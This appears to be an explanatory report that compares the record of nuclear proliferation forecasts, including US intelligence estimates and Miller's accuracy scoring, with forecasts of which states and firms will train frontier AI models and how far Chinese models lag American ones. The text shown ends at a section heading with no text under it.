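# Lessons from nuclear proliferation forecasting for predicting which states and firms build frontier AI

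## What was forecast about nuclear weapons, and what is being forecast about AI?

Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Since the late 1940s, intelligence agencies, politicians and independent scholars have tried to predict which country would get them next, when, and how many others would follow. Cold War analysts called the next, still unidentified, entrant the "Nth country", and the US intelligence agencies recorded their joint judgments in formal papers called National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). Enough decades have passed to check those predictions against events. Much more recent forecasts cover the similar question of which states and companies will build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given date.

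Scholars disagree about how much can be learned from comparing nuclear weapons with AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections: nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses everywhere, private companies do much of the AI research, and software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. Forecasting depends less on the analogy than policy does, because people predicting the spread of AI could repeat the mistakes of nuclear forecasters even if the technologies are not alike.

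### The nuclear forecasts and the outcome

In a 1949 report, US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953 and could not have one before 1950. The first Soviet test came a few months later. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, recounts this episode in Asterisk and describes the pessimism of the years that followed. By 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, had written that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to, though only three countries had the bomb at the time. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. His warning was based on a secret study from the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that listed eight candidates for the next ten years: China, Sweden,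 India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built weapons, though not all within ten years.

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of nuclear proliferation forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic, with independent experts more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. A forecast of an arsenal that never appears is a false positive. The 1949 report, which ruled out a Soviet bomb for that year, was a false negative.

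Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. South Africa built six weapons during the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990 but did not tell parliament about them until March 1993; international inspectors confirmed the dismantling that year, as NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* records. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, regards South Africa as the only country to have achieved a nuclear weapon capability and voluntarily given it up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons after the Soviet collapse, but those were Soviet weapons stationed on their territory.

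### What a bomb takes and what a frontier model takes

A state that wants a bomb needs fissile material, a design, an organisation and a decision.

The hard part of building a bomb is obtaining fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that a bomb needs, so a state must raise that share in an enrichment plant, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Each South African device contained an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Design is easier, since the basic knowledge did not stay secret for long. South Africa chose the simplest design, the "gun-type", which fires one piece of uranium into another. A state also needs an organisation that can build and run the plants and keep scientists, engineers and money committed to one goal for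 years. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that the decision whether to build explains most of the outcome, since the great majority of governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and chose not to. About two dozen countries still keep some of the means to build a bomb as a hedge.

Building a frontier model begins with a training run, in which computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating point operations). The largest runs now exceed 10^26 FLOP. A developer therefore needs specialised chips, electricity, data, skilled staff and a great deal of money.

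Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which they treat as the working unit at the frontier in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff for a further quarter to half. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and at that rate a single large run would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Power and cooling can take years to arrange, and researchers are scarce. Another input they identify is the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories, "which money alone does not buy".

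In both fields, it helps to separate technical capacity (the money, equipment, materials and trained people a project needs) from the decision to start the project and the skill to run it. Outsiders can assess capacity far more easily than the other two, for example by counting reactors or chips.

### Three things that "reaching frontier AI" can mean

Someone who predicts that a country "will have frontier AI by 2028" could mean any of three events, and the number of actors involved ranges from a handful to most of the world, depending on the event.

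The most demanding is training a model that is among the best in existence when it comes out. An organisation that trains such models itself, rather than using or copying them, is a frontier developer. Woodward and Rogoyski name Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI as examples. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta launched models in October 2026 that it says can compete at the frontier. That makes about five firms, all American. Whether China also has frontier developers depends on how strictly one reads "among the best". The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a figure Mahmood cited in testimony to a US congressional committee.

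A delay of that sort is a lag, the time between the first model to reach a level of capability and a given follower's first model at that level. Matching the frontier after a lag is much more common. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. How many other developers qualify depends on how long a lag one accepts. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a determined state can always build last year's model, since better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls nearly threefold after one year and more than twentyfold after three.

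So far the results of national programmes do not support this. CNAS, which keeps an index of government-backed AI projects, counted 21 that were training a national model from scratch in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024 (*The Rise of Sovereign AI*). All of them lag far behind the frontier, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom made one of the more serious attempts, training its model for 73 days on at most 1,536 chips. The argument about last year's model concerns what a state could do if it spent enough, and few states have spent that much.

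The least demanding event is running a copy of a model that someone else trained. Anyone with the file of weights and enough chips can do this, and developers of open-weight models such as Kimi K3 publish the file for anyone to download. Running a model takes inference compute, which costs far less than training. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to host capable models for its own government and critical services. Companies also host models on a large scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August 2026, twice the volume that passed through OpenAI's own developer interface at the end of March.

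No one has a full count of who runs copies of AI models. CNAS's index gives a sense of the scale by listing government-backed AI projects in 67 countries. Most of these projects are data centres and other infrastructure. Among the model projects that disclose their starting point, most adapt a foreign open-weight model. Nuclear proliferation has no counterpart to this copying, since nobody can duplicate fissile material from a file.

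Two practices do not fit neatly into this division. In distillation, a developer trains its own model but relies on the outputs of another developer's stronger one. Many countries also buy access to a model that stays on its developer's computers. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that a UN scientific panel treats using existing systems as one route to AI capacity, alongside running or adapting open models and building one's own. A forecast of who possesses frontier AI should not count bought access, because the supplier can end it.

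### A threshold that stays put and one that moves

South Africa's nuclear weapons had an estimated yield of 10 to 18 kilotons and the same basic design as the Hiroshima bomb. That design was nearly forty years old when the first operational device was ready in 1982, but it still made South Africa a nuclear-armed state. Building a first bomb is a fixed threshold. It can be unclear whether a state has crossed it (Israel built its weapons in secret, and India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion), but a state that has done so remains nuclear-armed unless it dismantles its weapons.

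An AI developer that stops improving its models falls behind the frontier. Nuclear forecasters did not face this problem, because a state remained a nuclear power even if another built a better bomb. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to reproduce in 2026, but would by then be far behind the best models. The firms at the frontier also change. In February 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the top American one, and by March 2026 an Anthropic model led by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that Meta would overtake Google within six months, and that Google might drop out of the top tier permanently if Meta kept up its spending, according to Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language report,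 *SemiAnalysis: Meta AI Could Overtake Google Within Six Months*.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, describes "frontier model" as a moving label that legislators tie to a fixed amount of training compute, which is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Forecasts of the number of frontier models depend heavily on whether the threshold is fixed or moving. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation a thousand times. No model had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2022, and about 24 had by the end of 2024. Their median forecast is that 165 models will have passed it by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. They also counted models within a factor of ten of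 the largest training run to date. On that measure, the median stays between 14 and 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80 per cent forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. It is usually clear whether "country X will have a bomb by 1973" came true, but "firm X will be at the frontier in 2028" cannot be scored until the forecaster has said how far behind the leader a firm can be and still count, and whether reaching the frontier for a month is enough.

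### Firms as well as states

Governments built every nuclear arsenal, so nuclear forecasters could make their lists by country. AI forecasters also have to consider firms, because companies build most of the notable models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. A forecast that names only "the United States" leaves out which firms will be at the frontier, how many there will be and whether any will drop out.

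An industry can look concentrated by country even when it is spread across many firms. Supply-chain economists measure concentration by squaring each producer's percentage share and adding up the squares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on choke points in the AI supply chain, puts the index for frontier models at about 490 by developer in 2025, roughly what twenty equal firms would produce. By nationality, the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, more concentrated than an even split between two countries, though the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models. Whether the United States or China leads depends on which models are counted. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, while the supply-chain paper, with a wider sample of 164, counts 79 from China and 68 from the United States.

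States still belong in the forecast because they can override the firms. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

### Three suspected errors

Critics say nuclear forecasters made three errors, any of which could recur in forecasts about AI. They put too much weight on technical capacity, as though any country that could build a bomb would eventually do so. They neglected organisational problems, which can keep a project from producing a working weapon even when it has enough money, equipment and trained people. They also overreacted to surprises, revising their expectations about many other countries after one unexpected test.

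## How accurate were the nuclear forecasts?

Critics tend to assume that nuclear forecasts were usually wrong. Yusuf's survey largely supports this view, since forecasters exaggerated both how many states would get the bomb and how soon. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, however, checked almost 200 individual judgments by US intelligence and found that close to four in five were right. Both findings can be correct, because Yusuf and Miller looked at different forecasters and counted different things.

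### Too many countries, and the wrong dates

According to Yusuf, every state that built nuclear weapons had appeared on a list of suspects beforehand, but the lists also included many states that never built them. If every country once ranked as a leading suspect had built weapons, there would be at least 19 nuclear powers, ten more than there are. Forecasters at various times thought it inevitable that Sweden, Japan and West Germany would build weapons, and none of them did. Most of the suspects never started a weapons programme.

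Two forecasts from 1966 show how much less accurate independent experts could be than the intelligence agencies. The British scholar Leonard Beaton foresaw eight new nuclear states between 1975 and 1985 and a total of 32 by 1995. Of his eight, only Pakistan and South Africa ever built weapons. In January 1966 the US agencies named only India as likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. They listed Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the other countries most likely to want weapons within a decade. Three of those four eventually built them, though Lavoy (2004) points out in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* that the agencies wrongly thought South Africa would need substantial outside help. Yusuf also complains that public forecasters rarely explained their methods. He found only two studies that did, both by the National Planning Association, in 1960 and 1961.

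The agencies were less reliable on dates. The table gives some of the forecasts that Yusuf collected for first nuclear tests.

| Country | Actual first test | What the agencies expected |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949 | between 1950 and 1953 (forecasts of 1946 and 1948) |
| China | 1964 | after 1967 (forecast of 1957); between 1962 and 1964 (forecast of 1960); 1963 or 1964 (forecast of 1963) |
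| India | 1974 | 1967 or 1968 (forecast of 1963); 1967 (forecast of 1966) |

The agencies expected the Soviet test too late and the Indian one too early. Their forecasts for China improved, but not steadily. In 1962, between two good forecasts, they thought a Chinese test might come several years after 1963. India shows why test dates are so hard to forecast. Lavoy judges that India could have produced a nuclear explosive a few years before 1974 if its government had ordered a crash programme. Even analysts who knew exactly what Indian engineers could do would have had to guess when a prime minister would give the order.

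President Kennedy's warning of March 1963 about 15 to 25 nuclear states is probably the best-known overestimate. At the end of the 1970s there were eight at most: the five that had tested by 1964, India, Israel and South Africa, which built its first device in 1979 but had no operational one until 1982. McNamara's memorandum, on which the warning was based, was much better. It estimated how many years most countries were from a first test and rated their motivation separately. Canada was only one or two years from a test, but its motivation was "very low". Among countries that had not yet tested, McNamara rated only China's motivation as high and only Israel's and Egypt's as moderate to high. He put Egypt more than ten years from a test. Anyone who looked for countries with a strong motive and a short path to a test would have picked China, Israel and possibly West Germany, but would have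 missed India. Yusuf notes that Kennedy did not mention motivation publicly, which heightened the fears of independent experts.

Forecasters were still making this kind of mistake forty years later. In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. The median respondent expected two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*).

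All three periods have now ended, and at most one new state has acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea tested a device in 2006, but it may not count, because the question excluded countries that already had a working weapon and North Korea had hinted strongly at a nuclear capability well before the test. The five-year forecast was not far off, but the longer ones were much worse. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, 60 expected two or more new states.

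Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, and he had chosen people whose opinions he respected. One of them, Michael Krepon, reviewed the five-year answers in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). To explain their pessimism, he quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who thought that the people interested in proliferation are the ones inclined to worry about it. That may be part of the explanation, but the tendency is not limited to proliferation experts. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, biases that Friedman says the general public shares.

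### Miller's count of the intelligence estimates

Yusuf's survey shows that many forecasts failed, but not what share. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, calculated that share for US intelligence between 1957 and 1966. He used the series of National Intelligence Estimates that began in June 1957 with a paper on what officials called the "Fourth Country problem", because three countries already had the bomb. The National Security Archive (2005) has published the declassified estimates, along with memoranda showing how officials requested them.

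Each estimate covers many countries, so Miller broke the texts into separate judgments about whether a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them. His *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* sets out the scoring. He dropped judgments with words such as "could", "might" or "possibly", about a fifth of the total, because no outcome could prove them wrong. Kennedy's forecast, which used "might", would also have been dropped. That left 199 testable judgments, each with odds and a time period, usually ten years. Miller compared them with Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's dataset of which countries pursued nuclear weapons and when. He counted a judgment as correct if the analysts had put the odds above 50 per cent and the event happened in the period, or below 50 per cent and it did not.

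The test is therefore about trying to get a bomb. A country that pursued weapons for years and gave up counts as a "yes".

Miller found that close to 80 per cent of the testable judgments were correct overall, but accuracy rose sharply between 1957 and 1960. The analysts got 38.9 per cent of 18 judgments right in 1957, 56.0 per cent of 25 in 1958, and 91.7 per cent of 36 in 1960. Accuracy slipped a little afterwards but stayed above 80 per cent in 1961 and 1963.

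Most countries do not seek nuclear weapons, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would usually be right. Any accuracy score should therefore be compared with the score that forecaster would get. This comparison can be made with Miller's data because the appendix gives the accuracy of "yes" and "no" judgments separately.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" judgments | 32, of which 43.8% correct | 51, of which 84.3% correct |
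| "No" judgments | 11, of which 63.6% correct | 105, of which 87.6% correct |
| All judgments correct | 49% | 87% |
| Score for always answering "no" | 58% | 64% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. In 1957–58, the country pursued weapons in 18 of the 43 cases (14 correct "yes" judgments and 4 wrong "no" judgments), so a forecaster who always said "no" would have been right in the other 25. The analysts were right less often than that in 1957–58, but in the 1960s their accuracy was more than twenty percentage points higher than always saying "no" would have achieved.

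The analysts also said "no" far more often in the 1960s, which must have helped their accuracy but explains only a small part of the gain. If their accuracy on each kind of judgment had stayed at its 1957–58 level, the greater share of "no" answers would have raised their overall accuracy from 49 to 57 per cent, whereas it actually rose to 87 per cent.

The type of mistake the agencies made also changed. In 1957–58, 18 of their 22 errors were false positives, where they judged that a country was seeking the bomb when it was not. In 1960–66, they made 21 errors in 156 judgments, and 13 of those were false negatives, where they missed a country that was seeking the bomb.

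The appendix also contains several robustness checks. When Miller replaced the Singh and Way data with Philipp Bleek's list of nuclear programmes, the share of correct judgments fell slightly to 75.3 per cent, and accuracy again jumped after 1958. When he kept only judgments about outcomes, the share rose to 83.3 per cent. A similar estimate from 1974, outside the main sample, was 89 per cent correct. The judgments are not independent, since West Germany and Japan account for 20 each and many others repeat a view from an earlier year. Miller therefore ran regressions that allow for differences between countries, and the improvement after 1958 remained at about 40 percentage points.

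*Learning to Predict Proliferation* attributes the improvement in the forecasts to learning. In the 1950s, the intelligence agencies had wrongly suspected seven countries at least twice each: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Their judgments of all seven were much more accurate in the 1960s. The improvement was also concentrated in countries that the agencies had identified in 1958 as targets for intelligence work. The agencies also checked their own forecasts, and the paper cites a 1960 CIA "validity study" of the 1958 estimate.

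This evidence is circumstantial, but the rival explanations in the appendix are weaker. Corona spy satellites began work at about the right time, in mid-1959, but their nuclear targets were places such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved most for Japan and US allies in Europe. Turnover on the board that oversaw the estimates is also a poor explanation, because 8 of its 13 members in 1958 had served in 1957 and the figure was the same in 1960. The analysts did not protect themselves by becoming vaguer either, since the share of untestable judgments was somewhat higher in the 1950s.

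### What a 75 per cent forecast was worth

The Brier score takes a forecast's confidence into account, whereas counting right and wrong answers treats a forecast of 55 per cent like one of 99 per cent. Lower scores are better. The appendix has the data to calculate the score, in tables that group the judgments by the odds attached to them and show how often the judgments in each group came true.

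In 1957–58 the analysts gave 17 judgments a 75 per cent chance. Six came true, or 35 per cent. Each of the six scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625, and each of the eleven failures scores (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625. The average is

(6 × 0.0625 + 11 × 0.5625) / 17 ≈ 0.39.

If the analysts had said 35 per cent every time, they would have scored about 0.23. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

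The difference between 0.39 and 0.23 has a simple meaning. If forecasts of probability *p* come true with frequency *f*, the average score is

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)².

The first term on the right, *f*(1 − *f*), remains even when the stated probability matches the frequency. The second term is the penalty for a probability that was too high or too low. For the 75 per cent forecasts of 1957–58, the penalty is (0.75 − 0.35)² = 0.16, about two-fifths of the total score.

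In 1960–66 the analysts gave 33 judgments a 75 per cent chance, and 25 (76 per cent) came true. About a quarter failed, as forecasts made at 75 per cent should. Their Brier score is 0.18, almost none of which comes from miscalibration.

The change was just as large among judgments the analysts treated as certain. Only 6 of 14 came true in 1957–58, compared with 29 of 31 in 1960–66. Across all rows, the Brier score improved from about 0.38 in 1957–58 to 0.12 in 1960–66. The early groups are small, and one misjudged country could appear in several of them, so the exact figures for 1957–58 are less reliable than the direction of the change.

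### Why scholars disagree about the record

Alex Bollfrass spent several years in government archives comparing how well American, British, East German and West German intelligence followed foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In a 2018 summary for Good Authority, a website on which political scientists explain their research, he reported that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, which is higher than Miller's figure of close to 80 per cent. The continental European agencies were wrong in half of their estimates. He also reported that, since the 1960s, agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it.

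Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount are much less impressed. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that preceded their 2014 article, describes the US record as uneven, with some programmes overestimated and others underestimated. Montgomery later reviewed US intelligence assessments of 16 suspected weapons programmes, from wartime Germany to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, reports that the United States had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of them.

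Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Montgomery started from countries suspected of having a programme, which leaves out the many for which "no" was easy to get right. He also gave one verdict per country, so a long series of sound reports on a programme can count as a single failure. Miller counted every testable judgment, including those about Denmark and Portugal.

The scholars also asked different questions. Miller looked at intentions, while Bollfrass and Montgomery focused more on capabilities and progress. These leave physical traces but come in degrees, so an analyst can be right that a programme exists and wrong by years about its first bomb. Yusuf's table of test dates contains many such errors, and yes-or-no scoring leaves out most of them. In Miller's terms, a 1957 judgment that China would seek a bomb within ten years was correct, but that year's estimate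 of the test date was off by at least three years.

Bollfrass and Montgomery still disagree about the direction of the errors, and such judgments can depend on when they were made. One claim that Montgomery counted as an overestimate was the American claim in the early 2000s that North Korea had stepped up a programme to enrich uranium. In 2010 he considered it dubious and thought that analysts had followed the policy of the day. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall full of centrifuges. The analysts may still have exaggerated in 2002, but their claim no longer looks like a simple false alarm.

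Yusuf and Miller differ mainly on what counts as a prediction. In 1960 the agencies listed Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium as countries that could acquire the means to build a bomb, but said none of them seemed interested. Yusuf treats this as a longer list of potential nuclear states. Under Miller's rules, a judgment that one of these countries would not seek weapons is a correct "no". Yusuf also criticises the agencies for contradicting themselves, for example by dropping Sweden and West Germany from the list of suspected proliferators between 1963 and 1966. Miller would call that learning, which is the better reading because neither country built a bomb.

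Accuracy also depends on whose forecasts are counted. Politicians and independent writers made the most extravagant ones, which are the ones people remember. The agencies made mistakes too. According to the Wilson Center, State Department analysts at first thought that West Germany and even Sweden were likely to go nuclear. But estimates that stayed secret for decades did little to shape the forecasters' reputation. Bollfrass adds that investigators and journalists in democracies expose intelligence failures but have little reason to report routine successes.

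From 1960 to 1966, US intelligence was therefore good at predicting who would try to build a bomb, but less accurate about when they would succeed. Nuclear forecasting's poor reputation fits the estimates of 1957–58 and those of independent experts in most periods.

### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Another defence of the pessimists is that a forecast can fail because a government acted on it. If a government hears that many countries are about to build the bomb and stops them, it would be unfair to count the forecast as an error.

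Lavoy describes how alarm about proliferation led the Kennedy administration to pursue a ban on above-ground nuclear tests and to propose a shared Atlantic nuclear force that would reduce West German interest in a national one. The force was never created, but the United States pressured West Germany in other ways. In 1968 governments concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. During the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both on a 1975 CIA list of potential nuclear states, to abandon their weapons work.

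Miller is one of the stronger advocates of this view. In an article on the aftermath of China's 1964 test, he argues that only India acquired an arsenal in response, and that this was to a significant extent because the United States saw the danger of further proliferation and worked to prevent it. He later argued in a book on American non-proliferation policy that US sanctions limited proliferation from the mid-1970s onwards. Julia MacDonald found this argument convincing in a roundtable on the book published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars.

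Nevertheless, his data are evidence against using prevention as a general excuse for wrong forecasts. According to the appendix, the estimates had already improved by 1960, before Kennedy took office, three years before the test ban and eight years before the 1968 treaty. Even in 1964 the agencies wrote that the test ban posed no significant technical problem for a small weapons programme. New safeguards under nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States cannot explain the improvement either, because the countries for which the estimates improved had all signed such agreements by 1957.

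The timing does not explain everything. American policy had plenty of time to falsify a ten-year forecast made in 1957. But analysts forecasting in 1960 for 1970 covered mostly the same years and policies, and they were right about nine times in ten. By 1960, a careful observer could foresee the effects of whatever was going to hold these countries back.

Prevention probably mattered most in West Germany. The appendix compares the estimates with later histories, including Gene Gerzhoy's study of how the United States thwarted West German nuclear ambitions. In 1960 and 1961, analysts correctly wrote that fear of the Soviet reaction and domestic opposition would restrain the government in Bonn. They did not mention American opposition until 1963, so the early forecasts were right partly because of a policy the analysts had left out.

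How much the objection matters also depends on what the forecaster predicted. South Korea and Taiwan worked on nuclear weapons before they gave in to pressure. A forecast that they would try was correct whatever Washington did next, and Miller scored efforts of this kind. American pressure can more easily falsify a forecast that a country will end up with a bomb, which is what Kennedy, Beaton and Lugar's respondents were talking about.

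Outside pressure to stop weapons programs does not fully explain the forecasts' errors. Even if West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would all have had weapons by the end of the 1970s without American pressure, the total would have been eleven nuclear states, well short of Kennedy's lower figure of 15. If only sanctions and military strikes kept Iran from a bomb after 2005, the median respondent to Lugar's survey would still have overestimated the number of new nuclear states by four.

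Kennedy's figure is somewhat easier to defend than the others' because he gave it while arguing for a test ban. McNamara's memorandum, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", was openly conditional. The ban came into force that October, so nobody can check the forecast for a world without one. Its effect on the number of nuclear states was probably modest, though. According to Lavoy, the CIA expected the ban to discourage most countries politically and psychologically, but not China, France or Israel. The government's own committee on atomic intelligence doubted that the cost of testing underground would deter a country that had decided to build nuclear weapons.

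## How have predictions about the AI frontier fared so far?

Predictions about the AI frontier have no record comparable to the 199 judgments about nuclear programmes that Miller could check against decades of history. The best-known AI predictions date from 2023 or later, and most lack a number or a deadline. Checking them is also hard because analysts disagree about which companies are at the frontier and how far behind the others are.

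### Who trains frontier models in late 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Four more American companies train large models of their own. China has many more such companies, and Gul thinks dozens of them make competitive models. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, follows four of them as China's leading laboratories.

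| Country | Position | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Competing for the lead | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| United States | At or near the frontier | Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) |
| United States | Training their own models | Amazon, Nvidia |
| China | Leading laboratories, some months behind | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai |
| China | Training their own models | ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan, MiniMax, Xiaomi, Meituan |

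There are three, five, nine or more than twenty frontier developers, depending on how far behind the leading model a developer can be and still count. They are based in one or two countries. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States.

Several of the Chinese companies would have been hard to name in advance. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the model race in June 2026. By the end of that month, its model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, although heavy use can reflect a low price as much as high quality. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, had already noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models at the domestic frontier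 (CAISI, 2025).

Other countries are further from the lead. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored slightly below one OpenAI had released eight months earlier, according to Epoch AI's data. In scaling01's view, Europe has the money and talent to compete but has not shown serious interest in doing so.

### How researchers measure a lag

To measure a lag, researchers give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. They then look up when the leaders first reached the follower's score.

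For the combined score they often use item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students by their answers to exam questions of differing difficulty. In the simplest version, a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A statistical fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, OpenAI's would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

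Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in a similar way. GPT-5 scores 150, and the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scored 155.1. Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed that score on 5 February, so Meta was two months behind.

A lag of this kind measures how long ago the frontier was at the level a follower has now reached. Estimating how long the follower will need to match today's best model requires a forecast. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the first measure. The same analyst expected Chinese developers to take eleven months to match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April.

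### The published lags

Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. In practice this is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. The table uses figures from Epoch AI, CAISI, scaling01, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Two of the rows use the Artificial Analysis index, a popular ranking by a company of that name.

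| Date | Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models, average since January 2023 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Best open model (GLM-5.2), Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
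| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

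Estimates of how far Chinese models trail US models range from about one month to fourteen. Some of this spread reflects real changes in the gap over time. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, fourteen months after its release, and that early lag raises Epoch AI's seven-month average. The estimates also depend on the measure used, since the same model can be two months behind on one and eight on another.

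### Why the measures disagree

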